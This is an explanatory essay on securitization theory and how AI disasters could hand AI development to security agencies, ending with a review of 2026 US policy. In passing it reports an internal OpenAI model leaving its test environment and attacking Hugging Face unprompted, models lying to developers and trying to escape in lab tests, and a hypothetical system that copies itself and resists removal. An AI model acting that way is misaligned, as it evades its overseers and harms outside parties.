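# Securitization of AI development after a disaster

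## What does it mean to securitize a technology?

Securitization is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies measures outside normal politics. Governments have securitized migration, epidemics and terrorism as well as hostile armies, and they could do the same to a technology. Artificial intelligence (AI) is an obvious candidate, since the systems that write software for a company can also help an attacker break into one. After a disaster involving AI, a government might hand the technology's development to its national-security agencies and accept secrecy, emergency orders or control of private companies in exchange for safety. AI safety is work to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, accident or loss of human control. The effect of securitization on that work depends partly on how securitization happens, which scholars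 of international relations have debated since the end of the Cold War.

The idea of securitization comes from a group at a peace research institute in Copenhagen, whom other scholars call the Copenhagen School. It grew out of a debate in the 1980s, when many researchers wanted "security" to cover poverty, migration and the environment as well as military force. Ole Wæver (1995), in *Securitization and Desecuritization*, objected that this would make the word cover all of politics. He also thought these researchers wrongly assumed, like the people they were criticising, that threats exist before anyone talks about them and that more security is always better. Wæver, Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde set out the full theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998).

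### From a claim to an emergency

Wæver used the philosophy of language to explain what makes something a security problem. J. L. Austin had pointed out that some sentences do something as well as describe something. Saying "I promise" makes a promise, and the right person can name a ship by saying the right words. Philosophers call these speech acts. Wæver argued that a state's representative also performs a speech act by calling a development a matter of security, because doing so claims a special right to use any means needed to stop it.

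The 1998 book supplied the other parts of the theory. A securitizing actor declares that something threatens the existence of a referent object, the thing to be protected, which is usually a state but sometimes an economy, a religious community or an ecosystem. An audience, which may be the public, a parliament or a small circle of officials, then accepts or rejects the claim. Until the audience accepts it, there is only an attempt, called a securitizing move. Once it does, the actor can take extraordinary measures, which break or suspend the usual rules. *Securitization theory and securitization studies* (Taureck, 2006) observes that anyone may try this but few have the power to succeed. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), an online guide to the theory, likewise says the central actors are ministers, governments and military or economic elites, because audiences tend to believe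 them.

E-IR's *Securitisation Theory*, a chapter from a student textbook, analyzes President François Hollande's speech after the Paris attacks of 13 November 2015, which has all the parts of securitization. Hollande declared that France was at war, described the Islamic State group as a threat to the whole world that the international community had to destroy, and announced border controls and a state of emergency. In the following months, French forces stepped up their strikes in Syria, and the police gained domestic powers that many people in France found hard to accept.

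The theory places every issue on a scale from non-political to politicized to securitized. Governments don't deal with non-political issues. When an issue is politicized, officials make rules and spend money on it, and people argue in public about whether the rules are good. When an issue is securitized, leaders have removed it from that argument. An issue's position on the scale is a poor guide to how much harm it does. Road accidents kill far more people each year than terrorists do, but they have stayed in ordinary politics. A spelling checker is non-political and software that screens job applicants is politicized, though either could in principle move.

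This sequence can happen whether or not the danger is real. The coronavirus was real when leaders in 2020 declared war on it and shut down public life. Saddam Hussein had no ready stock of weapons of mass destruction, yet George W. Bush persuaded a majority of Americans that he did. *'Securitization' revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2015), a review of the field, opens with this episode. Officials have also exaggerated real dangers, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, finds a long tradition of such appeals to fear in both American parties. When Wæver writes that "something is a security problem when the elites declare it to be so", he is describing a political category and leaving open how large the danger is. According to Taureck, people can use the theory to study what security does but must look elsewhere to learn what it should be.

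Writers on the subject do not always stay within that limit. E-IR accepts that the Islamic State group existed and carried out attacks, but concludes that the politics of terrorism is about "threat magnification" because death tolls in Western Europe were higher in the 1970s and 1980s. That may be good evidence, but it comes from outside the theory. The same limit applies to AI. Someone can believe that AI systems might one day kill millions and still think that military control and secrecy are a poor way to prevent it, or think the danger is mostly hype and still see that officials have fully succeeded in securitizing it.

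### Why Wæver wanted less security

Wæver modelled his concept of security on war. In a war, each side has to use everything it has, because defeat would take away its power to decide anything else. Once a political decision starts the war, it follows its own rules. Treating an issue as a security matter has some of the same effects. Other considerations have to wait, and the people in charge of defence also judge what defence requires. Leaders can therefore use the security label to take control of an issue, and Wæver thought there was no easy way to stop them.

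Wæver's main case was communist Eastern Europe, where leaders treated almost any contact with the West as a danger to the system. During détente, Western governments tried to reduce that fear. They accepted the existing borders and regimes for the time being, to give Eastern leaders fewer excuses for repression, and moved disputes over human rights and travel into negotiation. Wæver's slogan for the approach was "less security, more politics!" He claims only that it softened those societies before the revolutions of 1989, which is a cautious reading of a single episode. Returning an issue from emergency treatment to ordinary politics is called desecuritization, and the 1998 book describes it as the "optimal long range option".

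In the same chapter, Wæver collected warnings against turning the environment into a security issue, and they apply to technology with little change. Security thinking assumes a contest of wills, but most environmental damage is unintentional, as an accident with an AI system would be. It gives the job to centralised state bodies, which may suit an invasion but fits badly with a problem spread over many countries and firms. It divides people into "us" and "them", which draws attention away from one's own part in causing the problem. It also defends existing arrangements, whether or not they deserve it. The first warning applies least well to AI, because a hostile state or a criminal group may use the technology to cause harm on purpose.

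Many people think Wæver was too pessimistic about securitization. The Carnegie Endowment notes that appeals to fear often worked. President Harry Truman got the money for Greece and Türkiye in the late 1940s, and then for the reconstruction of Western Europe, by describing a worldwide communist threat. The same language fed the Red Scare, which ruined lives across the country and eventually turned on members of Truman's own administration. Research on HIV/AIDS that Baele and Thomson summarise in *Securitization Theory* found similarly mixed effects. Calling the epidemic a security threat raised awareness and released money, but it also favoured national responses over cooperation and moved work from civil society towards military and intelligence organisations. Some writers on climate change want securitization because they think nothing else will mobilise enough effort. The political theorist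 Rita Floyd has proposed conditions under which it would be morally right. Taureck quotes Wæver himself allowing that an analyst may occasionally have to use "the dubious instrument of securitisation" to keep insecurity and violence down.

Desecuritization, or ceasing to treat an issue as a security matter, is difficult. A minister cannot achieve it by announcing that the danger has passed, because the announcement keeps everyone talking about danger. *Reconstructing desecuritisation* (Hansen, 2012) found that published case studies used the term for four different things. People may stop speaking of an issue as a security matter while the larger conflict goes on, as happened during détente. A new threat may replace the old one. The parties may resolve the danger, so that the issue returns to public debate. Or people may stop discussing the issue altogether, so that the emergency ends but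 the people the issue endangers are no longer heard. A parliament would still debate rules for AI after the third outcome, but not after the fourth.

### Words, audiences and routines

The 1998 book is ambiguous on the central question of how securitization happens. In some passages the utterance itself securitizes an issue, just as saying "I promise" makes a promise. In others, an actor first makes a case and an audience then becomes convinced. *WMD WMD WMD*, an article on the political use of that abbreviation, links this ambiguity to Austin's distinction between what a speaker does in saying something and what the speaker brings about by saying it. Warning is an example of the first, since a warning still counts if nobody heeds it, and persuading is an example of the second, since a listener has to change their mind. If securitization is like warning, an analyst studies speeches, but if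 it is like persuading, the analyst has to study listeners.

Thierry Balzacq, a political scientist, has done much to move the field towards the second reading. He argues that securitization happens between a speaker and an audience in a particular setting, and that the setting can decide the result. With Léonard and Ruzicka, he reviews attempts to separate the immediate occasion (a summit, an interview, a parliamentary debate) from the wider surroundings of class, culture and institutions. A warning about AI that a conference ignored might win a vote a week after a catastrophe. McDonald, in *Securitization and the Construction of Security*, adds that the original framework is too narrow because it covers only the speech of dominant actors, the moment at which they intervene, and the naming of threats. Vuori defends the older reading, arguing that an analyst can treat security as a speech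 act and still take context seriously, and that doing so keeps responsibility with the people who speak. This is a real advantage, because if setting and habit explain everything, it becomes hard to hold a minister to account for declaring a threat.

Critics also complain that nobody can tell when securitization has succeeded. Under the 1998 book's definition, a claim must resonate enough to make emergency measures possible to justify, but the book gives no way to measure resonance. One researcher proposed looking for a change of policy, but policies change by degrees. A claim can also have more than one audience. In 2003 Prime Minister Tony Blair failed to win over the British public on invading Iraq but won the vote in Parliament, the audience that could authorise the war. Balzacq and colleagues use this case to distinguish moral support from a formal mandate, which is probably the most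 useful fix to the theory so far. A formal mandate leaves a record, such as a vote, an order or a budget line, while moral support has to be estimated from polls and guesswork.

The evidence behind the theory has other faults. Researchers have mostly studied securitizing moves that worked, so they know less about why others fail. Baele and Thomson report that researchers rarely explain how they chose the speeches they analyse. Most cases come from Europe, and the theory has never caught on in the United States, where much of the argument about AI takes place. Vuori has applied it to China, after adapting the theory's ideas of audience and extraordinary politics to a country without competitive elections.

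A group of scholars associated with Paris go further than Balzacq's concern with audiences and doubt that securitization needs a dramatic speech. Didier Bigo describes a field of professionals, including police, border guards and intelligence officers, who group migration, asylum, drug trafficking and terrorism together and treat them with the same tools. Balzacq found that once European Union databases for different purposes could exchange information, some of the officials who used them became security professionals. Tugba Basaran studied waiting zones inside airports, which look like an exception to normal law, and found that governments had often created them through ordinary legislation. If these scholars are right, looking only for broken rules would miss many cases of securitization. An AI company could come under the influence of security agencies through lawful and routine contracts,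 staff clearances and shared computer systems, without anyone declaring an emergency. This approach has the opposite weakness to Wæver's, because it finds security in so many routines that it becomes hard to say what would not count as security.

### Threats and risks

An official can also take a danger very seriously without treating it as an enemy. Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, distinguishes this way of speaking from securitization. He defines threats as direct causes of harm and risks as the conditions that make harm possible. A burglar is a threat, for example, while a row of houses with broken locks is a risk. He calls presenting an issue as a risk "riskification". A plainer term is risk framing, which means treating an issue as a continuing hazard to manage through precaution and regulation, without invoking an enemy or an emergency.

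Someone who frames a problem as a threat has to identify what will do the harm and persuade others that it is urgent. In return, they gain permission to break rules until the threat is defeated, which is possible in principle. Someone who frames it as a risk has to show which conditions raise the chance of harm and what it would cost to change them. This gives them permission to inspect, set standards and require precautions within ordinary law, and the work never finishes because the conditions never quite go away. Corry tested the distinction on climate change and argued that much of what other scholars had described as its securitization was better understood as risk politics, which promotes long-term precaution.

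Risk framing has dangers of its own. Corry was answering writers who held that talk of risk is worse than talk of threats, because it extends exceptional measures to dangers that are merely possible and then leaves the measures in place for good. He replied that risk politics follows a different logic, but did not claim that it is harmless. Aanonsen and Knudsen's *Riskification and the production of threat* shows why the worry persists. It compares EINSTEIN, the US government's system for detecting intrusions into its computer networks, with parts of Prevent, a British counter-terrorism programme. Both belong to a shift from stopping threats towards calculating and governing risk, and in both cases security officials do the calculating. Framing a danger as a risk therefore does not guarantee civilian control, and it matters less than who holds the powers and whether outsiders can challenge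 them.

### One blackout, three framings

The differences are easier to see in a hypothetical case. Suppose an unidentified group rents access to a commercial AI model and uses it to find and exploit flaws in an electricity network's control software. Four million people lose power for two weeks in winter. Water pumps stop, hospitals run short of generator fuel, and several hundred people die. Within days, investigators establish that the attackers relied on the model and that the network's operator had known about one of the flaws for a year without fixing it. For months, they cannot establish whether a foreign government backed the group. Three speakers describe the attack.

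The head of government goes on television and blames a foreign state. The nation is the referent object (the thing said to be under threat), and the audience that matters is the legislature, which can grant powers and money. National-security staff take charge, with the intelligence agencies and the military's cyber command. They may classify the technical evidence, order the company to hand over the model and cut off its customers abroad, keep foreign researchers out of its laboratories, and retaliate. The government can act quickly because it doesn't have to hold a hearing before shutting off the attackers' access. But the framing depends on there being an enemy, and proving that there is one will take months. The unrepaired flaw, a domestic failure, is overlooked, and engineers at other electricity companies can't read evidence they could learn from.

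The energy regulator, backed by a civilian agency for AI, presents the blackout as a hazard made likely by weaknesses such as the known flaw, the lack of any way to run the network by hand, and the sale of a powerful model to customers nobody had checked. Civilian officials lead the response, together with accident investigators and the courts. They may inspect the network and the AI company, require tests before a model's release, set deadlines for repairs and make firms liable for damage. They may not seize the company or jail an engineer for describing the flaw in public, and they will probably publish their report. The police still hunt the attackers, as they would after an arson. This approach deals with the causes that will still be there next winter, but it is slow and gives companies time to lobby. If a hostile state was responsible and means to strike again, new standards due in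 two years offer little protection.

A group of scientists and some heads of government describe the blackout as a warning to humanity. They argue that next time the AI system may act without any attacker's instructions, and that no country can protect itself alone. Scholars call this macrosecuritization, securitization in which the thing to protect is larger than a nation. No existing body has clear authority to take charge, so leaders would have to act together through the United Nations Security Council or create something new by treaty. They might halt the training of more capable models everywhere and send inspectors into data centres, including those of the countries that proposed the halt. Of the three framings, this one permits the most extensive measures but is the hardest to get accepted, since rival governments have to accept it too and any of them can refuse. It also has the least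 direct factual support, because a regional blackout, however deadly, is far from the end of humanity, and the speakers have to argue that it foreshadows something worse. Humanity also has no government of its own, and Wæver noticed a difficulty with every such referent object: society, for example, "never speaks, it is only there to be spoken for".

Other combinations are possible. *The securitisation of climate change*, a comparison of Germany, Mexico, Turkey and the United States, sorts framings by two separate questions, whether people mean to protect a territory, individuals or the planet, and whether they speak of threats or risks. A government could therefore treat the blackout as a danger to the whole world and respond with gradual work on international standards, or treat it as a purely national matter and leave it to the energy regulator. Governments mix these vocabularies freely.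 In 2014, President Barack Obama called the Ebola epidemic a potential threat to global security, and in the same speech he announced an American military command centre in Liberia to support civilian relief workers.

If Balzacq is right about context, which speaker prevails after the blackout will depend heavily on arrangements made before it. An intelligence agency that already has cleared staff inside the AI company can begin work on the first morning, while a civilian regulator with no such staff has to ask for access. The agency might sign a new data-sharing contract with the company that week under procurement law, without a vote or a speech. An analyst using Bigo's method would start with that contract, which Wæver's method would miss.

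## Does a disaster usually put a technology in the hands of security agencies?

Usually it does not. After air crashes, oil spills, earthquakes and reactor accidents, governments have mostly tightened civilian rules and left the technology with the companies and regulators that already ran it. Security agencies have gained most when people blamed an enemy for the harm, as Americans did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. An AI disaster could lead to either response, and for the first few weeks nobody may know whether anyone intended it.

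### How a shock becomes a policy

The political scientist Thomas Birkland studies focusing events, which are sudden, harmful and widely noticed events that push an issue up the political agenda. Officials and the public learn of such an event at almost the same time. People who would rather keep the issue quiet lose the chance to act before the public knows, and groups that had been losing the argument get another chance to make their case. Birkland compared American earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The wreck of the tanker *Exxon Valdez* in 1989 ended a deadlock of more than a decade in Congress over who should pay for oil spills. After earthquakes, seismologists and engineers came forward with proposals for safer buildings. Hurricanes could do as much damage, but no comparable group of experts came forward after them, so Congress mostly discussed relief money.

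Many disasters get attention without changing any law. Birkland's idea is also hard to test, because an analyst can tell only afterwards whether an event focused attention. Most of the research covers short events. The COVID-19 pandemic, which lasted years, fits the idea less well, and so would harm from AI that built up gradually.

A shock does not come with a ready policy response either. John Kingdon, another political scientist, studied American health and transport policy and concluded that problems, proposed solutions and political moods develop more or less separately. As Cairney and Jones (2016) explain in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach*, major policy change happens only when all three come together, during a short period he calls a policy window. Attention can shift to a new problem overnight, but a workable proposal takes years to develop. People he calls policy entrepreneurs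 therefore prepare their solutions early and wait for a problem to attach them to.

The policy adopted after a disaster may be older than the disaster and fit it badly. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act six weeks after the September 2001 attacks, but the US Justice Department had asked for some of its surveillance powers years earlier. *Will there be warning shots?*, part of an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a more extreme example. Some members of the US government already wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein, and they used the same attacks, organised mainly from Afghanistan, as a reason to invade Iraq.

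Proposals for handling AI incidents already exist. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) would require companies to write a "national security case" before they release an advanced system and to report any incident promptly to a government agency. The agency would contain the incident, then use extensive access to the compromised system to gather intelligence and strengthen the country's defences. A civilian agency could do all of this, but a plan that already describes AI incidents in the language of national security would make it easier to choose an intelligence agency instead right after a blackout.

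The evidence for Kingdon's framework is weaker than its popularity suggests. Cairney and Jones examined 41 studies, most of them from a specialist's list of good examples, and found that few engaged seriously with wider theories of policy and some did not show a full grasp of Kingdon's concepts. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, found 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited the framework, of which 334 applied it. They also repeat an earlier complaint that researchers use the same words with different meanings. Researchers have mostly used the framework to explain decisions after the fact, which is much easier than predicting which proposal will win.

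### Do emergency powers go away?

The economic historian Robert Higgs described a ratchet effect, in which powers taken in a crisis tend to shrink afterwards, but not to their earlier level. Because government was already growing before each crisis, Higgs argued that its size afterwards should be compared with the size it would have reached without the crisis. If the two later match, the crisis made no lasting difference.

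Higgs argued that crises can have lasting effects on government because they leave behind agencies and legal precedents and change what people think a government may properly do. In an emergency, the public wants immediate action without much consultation, so officials are freer to follow their own preferences. Officials also have a reason to command what they need instead of buying it, because the public sees taxes but not the cost of an order. Higgs's example was military conscription. A government that ordered an AI company to hand over computing capacity would hide the expense in the same way.

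Studies of public spending give this account mixed support. *Crises and government* (2018) found that government tended to be larger five years after a currency crisis, and larger still after ten. Durevall and Henrekson (2010), in *The Futile Quest for a Grand Explanation of Long-Run Government Expenditure*, tested the idea on Swedish and British data going back to the nineteenth century. They found some sign of a ratchet between the world wars, though it was apparently short-lived. The ratchet they found in Britain after 1948 was stronger, but it came from spending that rose fast in good years. They concluded that the ratchet is not a general cause of government growth. The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted in *Cowen and Crisis Reconsidered*, also uses Sweden as a counterexample. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and had a fairly mild depression in the 1930s, yet it has one of the largest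 governments in the rich world.

All of this evidence concerns spending, but Higgs cared more about the reach of government authority. A power to read phone records or to delay the release of an AI model costs almost nothing, so it would barely show up in spending data. Nobody has a good measure of reach, so the ratchet is plausible but poorly tested where it matters most for AI. Some powers do lapse. Congress ended the bulk collection of Americans' phone records in 2015, and the section of the PATRIOT Act that the government had used to justify it expired in 2020.

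### An attack, a satellite and a reactor

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US security agencies took over access to aviation but left its development alone. The attacks killed nearly 3,000 people, and the government named the organisation responsible within days. The PATRIOT Act made it easier for investigators to watch suspects and share what they learned. In November 2002 Congress created the Department of Homeland Security out of 22 existing agencies, a version of an idea that a government commission had proposed early in 2001. Federal employees replaced private contractors in airport screening. But the airlines remained private, and the civilian Federal Aviation Administration went on certifying aircraft and studying how to make them safer.

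Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, hurt nobody, but its launch by the Soviet Union on 4 October 1957 made Americans who had known vaguely about Soviet missiles realise that one could reach them. In February 1958 the Pentagon set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) to run advanced military projects, including some in space. That July, President Dwight Eisenhower signed the law that created NASA, a civilian agency, which absorbed an existing civilian aeronautics committee with about 8,000 staff and its own laboratories. NASA ran the public space programme, while the CIA and the Air Force ran spy satellites in secret. The shock also made the government spend more and move faster. Within a year Congress passed a law funding science education in the name of defence, and by 1959 the budget of the National Science Foundation had tripled. An AI disaster could likewise speed up development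 rather than produce caution.

Nuclear power grew out of a weapons programme, but the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, did not return it to military control. On 28 March 1979, a cooling fault and mistakes in the control room caused a reactor core to partly melt. Very little radiation escaped and nobody died at the time, but about 140,000 people left their homes. President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission, and its report led the civilian Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reform operator training, emergency planning and control room design. In December the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and compares their results so that managers have to answer to their peers. The accident still hurt the industry, which cancelled many planned reactors, and regulators approved no new ones until 2012.

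### Disasters nobody has seen

Governments sometimes bring in security agencies before any disaster has happened. They treated nuclear weapons as a matter of survival before anyone had exploded one. For computer networks, the main study is Hansen and Nissenbaum's *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School* (2009). They argue that the security of a network or a single user matters politically because people connect it to something larger, such as the state, the nation or the economy. Officials made that connection largely by describing catastrophes that had not happened, in which one attack would knock out power, banking and transport within minutes. Hansen and Nissenbaum call this hypersecuritization.

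Someone who warns of a catastrophic cyberattack doesn't have to show that one has happened before, and opponents can't prove that one won't happen. The warning is easier to believe because almost everyone has had a computer virus or a stolen password. Technical experts also gain authority, because their judgments look neutral and few politicians can check them. The article's case is Estonia in 2007, where attackers flooded the websites of banks, newspapers and ministries with traffic during a dispute over a Soviet war memorial. Nobody died, but some commentators called it the first cyber war, and NATO's new cyber defence centre opened in Tallinn the following year.

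We cannot tell from one case how often an imagined disaster puts a technology in the hands of security agencies, and years of warnings about AI drew little response from governments. But AI fits the pattern well. If a model broke into a simulated power network in a classified test, the result could persuade a cabinet as effectively as a real blackout, and the public could not judge it. The American measures of 2026 came before any AI system had caused a disaster on the scale of 11 September.

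### What decides who takes charge

Whether there is an enemy to blame seems to matter most. The September 11 attacks had one and led to control by security agencies, Three Mile Island had none and led to civilian regulation, and Sputnik, which involved a rival that had not attacked anyone, led to a mixture of the two. Three cases are too few to prove this, especially since shocks with an enemy also tend to involve a weapon and secret evidence. It also matters whether the harm looks like the work of a weapon or an accident. People partly choose which way to describe it, as the three speakers did with the hypothetical blackout.

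Existing staff and powers can outweigh both. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Army handled much of the contracting and distribution for new vaccines, although no enemy had attacked, because it had people who could buy and move things quickly. In May 2021 a criminal gang locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the south-eastern United States. The company shut the pipeline down, and petrol stations ran out of fuel. Within three weeks the Transportation Security Administration, which also handles airport security, ordered pipeline companies to report cyberattacks. It could act quickly because it already had legal authority over pipeline security, though it had previously relied on voluntary guidelines.

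Secrecy also affects whether security agencies take control. American officials could send reports on Three Mile Island to other countries because the reports contained no secrets. When the evidence comes from spies or intercepted messages, only people with clearances can read it, which makes them the obvious people to decide how to respond. An agency may also classify evidence to keep control, so secrecy may result from security control as well as cause it.

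### Four AI disasters

If a hostile state used an AI system to shut down hospitals or water supplies, the circumstances would favour security agencies, because there would be an enemy, the software would have served as a weapon, the evidence would be secret and military cyber units would already be at work. The public would probably be angry mostly at the foreign government rather than at the technology. Leaders might conclude that they need better AI for defence, and sooner. Safety researchers who wanted a slowdown would then have to ask for it during something like a war.

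After a criminal attack, law enforcement would probably pursue the criminals while companies faced new rules. This happened after the Colonial Pipeline attack, when the FBI recovered part of the ransom and pipeline companies became subject to new rules. For AI, similar rules might require companies to check their customers or block dangerous requests. The response would be harsher if the criminals had used a model whose files anyone can download, since no company could cut off their access, or if they had made a biological weapon, as the sender of the anthrax letters did in 2001. The response would depend more on how much the attack disrupted ordinary life than on its technical sophistication. The Colonial attack drew in the White House even though it never reached the pipeline's controls. In 2015, hackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, which alarmed specialists far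 more than the public.

Civilian regulators would probably handle an AI accident, as they did Three Mile Island. If software managing drug doses made the same mistake in several hundred hospitals on the same night, health regulators, courts and insurers would know how to deal with the faulty product, and the military would not be involved. Two things could prevent this. The United States has no AI regulator with licensing powers like those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, so a government that wanted to act quickly might turn to any agency that employed AI experts, including security agencies. Investigators might also be unable to explain the failure. *Will there be warning shots?* recounts that after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, engineers could identify the probable causes and build a safer spacecraft. AI developers usually respond to unwanted behaviour by retraining the system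 until it happens less often. Without a known cause, a commission has less to recommend, and a minister can more easily call the danger mysterious.

The outcome is hardest to predict when the system itself acts against its operators' wishes, for example by copying itself onto other people's computers and resisting attempts to remove it. No government would be behind it, and there may be nobody to arrest except the people who built it. Although the law would treat the system as a defective product, it would behave like an intruder, so cyber agencies would join the search for copies on the first day and might stay involved afterward. In the one mild example so far, in 2026, an internal OpenAI model left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without instructions to do so. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, examined what had gone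 wrong at OpenAI. Nobody had died, however, and if people had, the government might not have left the inquiry to outsiders.

These four cases may look alike at first, and ministers would have to act before investigators could tell them apart. A wrong guess could put security agencies in charge of the response to an accident. If Higgs is right about agencies and precedents, correcting that mistake would not fully reverse its effects.

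### Would a warning shot change anything?

People who work on AI risk use the term "warning shot" for an event that makes a much worse danger believable while leaving time to prevent it. Many of them expect such an event to bring governments together, and a few openly hope it will. Nuclear accidents have only sometimes had that effect. The 1986 Chernobyl accident led to two binding treaties within five months, while Three Mile Island led to none and Fukushima in 2011 led only to a voluntary plan. Agreements seem to follow when the harm crosses borders, its cause is clear, a trusted international body already exists, a remedy is ready and the leading governments have compatible interests.

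Efforts to protect the ozone layer met nearly all of these conditions. Chemists warned in 1974 that common refrigerants could destroy ozone, and industry held off regulation for a decade. When scientists found the hole over Antarctica in 1985, a United Nations agency had already prepared the negotiations, and the chemical company DuPont had profitable substitutes to sell. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later. COVID-19 was far more frightening and crossed every border, but its origin remained in dispute and governments bought vaccines for their own citizens first. The resulting treaty took more than three years to negotiate, has no means of enforcement and does not include the United States. This comparison rests on a handful of famous cases, and the conditions overlap. Still, AI does badly on several of the conditions, since the cause of a failure may be unclear, there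 is no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the two leading countries are rivals.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a mathematical model of a race between AI developers to explain why even a frightening event might not slow them. Each developer compares the value of deploying first with the value of coming second. A disaster would harm both equally, so the expected harm cancels out of the comparison, even after a warning shot makes them expect more of it. If each thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, the warning speeds up the race, because letting the rival win now looks more dangerous. The result depends on the assumptions that disaster strikes winner and loser alike and that coming second is worth almost nothing. Liability law could make the first assumption false by requiring the developer that caused the harm to pay for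 it. Agreements to share very large profits, known as windfall clauses, could make the second false. In the model, a disaster could therefore still help if it were bad enough to make governments introduce such rules.

*Will there be warning shots?* doubts that AI incidents would prompt a useful response. Models have already lied to their developers and tried to escape in laboratory tests, and the paper describes humanity's reaction as "a collective shrug". Each incident is only slightly worse than the last, so it never becomes news. The paper's main comparison is COVID-19. Experts had warned for years that a laboratory accident might start a pandemic, and many thought afterwards that one might have done so. Yet governments did not agree on a ban on gain-of-function research, which deliberately makes viruses more dangerous, and the subject became more partisan. If terrorists used AI to make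 a pathogen, AI companies might argue that the world needed more powerful AI to defend itself. The companion expects a useful response only where people have prepared one in advance, which is Kingdon's point.

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues in *Locked Down* (2026) that state control over AI grows with each scare and doesn't require a single great disaster. In his account, an official worried about one danger, such as theft of a model or an attack on small banks, demands a sweeping restriction. Critics force the government to accept a milder version, which then stays in place. Companies cooperate even when the law doesn't require it, partly because they fear something worse and partly because their own products alarm them. Once an agency sees new models before anyone else, it can delay a release by taking longer over its tests. Governments failed to contain encryption software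 in the 1990s, but Leicht thinks they can contain advanced AI, because it depends on scarce chips, enormous data centres and investors who need the government's goodwill.

Both predictions could come true. After a scare, security agencies might gain lasting control over who can use the most capable models while companies kept training them much as before. The public would then get more secrecy and little extra safety. Aviation went partly this way after 2001, except that it already had a strong civilian safety regulator. Most of Leicht's evidence comes from a few recent months in one country, and it will take years to learn how many of those restrictions survive.

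## What have governments done so far when AI alarmed them?

For most of 2026, the United States government asked AI companies to cooperate, but once, in June, it used a secret letter to make one of them withdraw its two most capable models worldwide. Officials were afraid of how well new models could break into computers, but no disaster had happened. When OpenAI's models did break into another company in July, nobody was hurt. This record shows how American officials tend to react when AI alarms them, but it is not enough to determine what they would do after an attack or accident that killed thousands of people.

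### The warning in April

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, raised the first alarm in April, when it declined to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. In the company's tests, the model had found hidden software flaws on a scale beyond any existing tool or human team. According to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, Anthropic said Mythos could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave the model only to selected organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* puts their number at about 150.

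On 7 April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called a group of bank chiefs to the Treasury. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that the two officials wanted the banks to know about Mythos and similar models and to protect their systems. Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on television, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026).

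The meeting had most of the parts of a securitizing move. Two officials named a threat, the banking system was the thing at risk, and the audience was a handful of executives. But no rule changed, and the bankers were free to ignore the advice, although few would ignore the Treasury and the Federal Reserve together. *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, treats the private briefing as a procedural problem. Only five large banks took part, although smaller banks also depend on software with hidden flaws.

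The government was divided over how serious the danger was. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Abandons FDA for AI Proposal*, Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and national cyber director Sean Cairncross saw a national-security emergency, while David Sacks, until recently the president's adviser on AI, and his allies in venture capital saw a competitive asset that needed protection. Hassett suggested licensing AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, but Wiles reportedly played the idea down. There was friction even among the worried officials. Bessent thought a senior White House cyber official was moving too slowly, according to Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026), in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy*.

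The worried officials wrote an executive order, which Trump was due to sign in front of company executives on 21 May. He cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already on their way. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, report that Sacks had called Trump that morning to warn that voluntary reviews could become compulsory and give China the lead. Trump then told reporters he did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

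This securitizing move failed because the only audience whose approval mattered was Trump, and he was more worried about a different danger. The public seems to have been easier to persuade. Polls showed strong support for federal rules on AI, according to CSIS, and days before the ceremony Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures in Trump's movement had urged him to make testing mandatory.

### A voluntary order with a secret test

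Trump signed a milder version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. Most of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is about defending government networks and critical infrastructure. It also creates a Treasury-led clearinghouse where agencies and companies can coordinate finding and fixing software flaws.

Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects secret government networks, decides whether a new AI model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director uses a classified set of tests that measure how well the model can hack. Developers can ask for the decision while a model is still in development. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as operators of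 critical infrastructure, and may let officials help choose those partners. The earlier draft had allowed 90 days. The order expressly does not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance for new models.

A company can therefore withhold a model, but the NSA can still judge it. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, wrote that "you can't see or contest" the benchmark. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* makes a similar complaint. This secrecy is the order's clearest departure from normal rules, since a company can usually read the standard it has to meet. There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests of hacking ability secret, because publishing them could help attackers and would let developers train their models to score low. But officials could have published the threshold or let outside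 experts with clearances check it.

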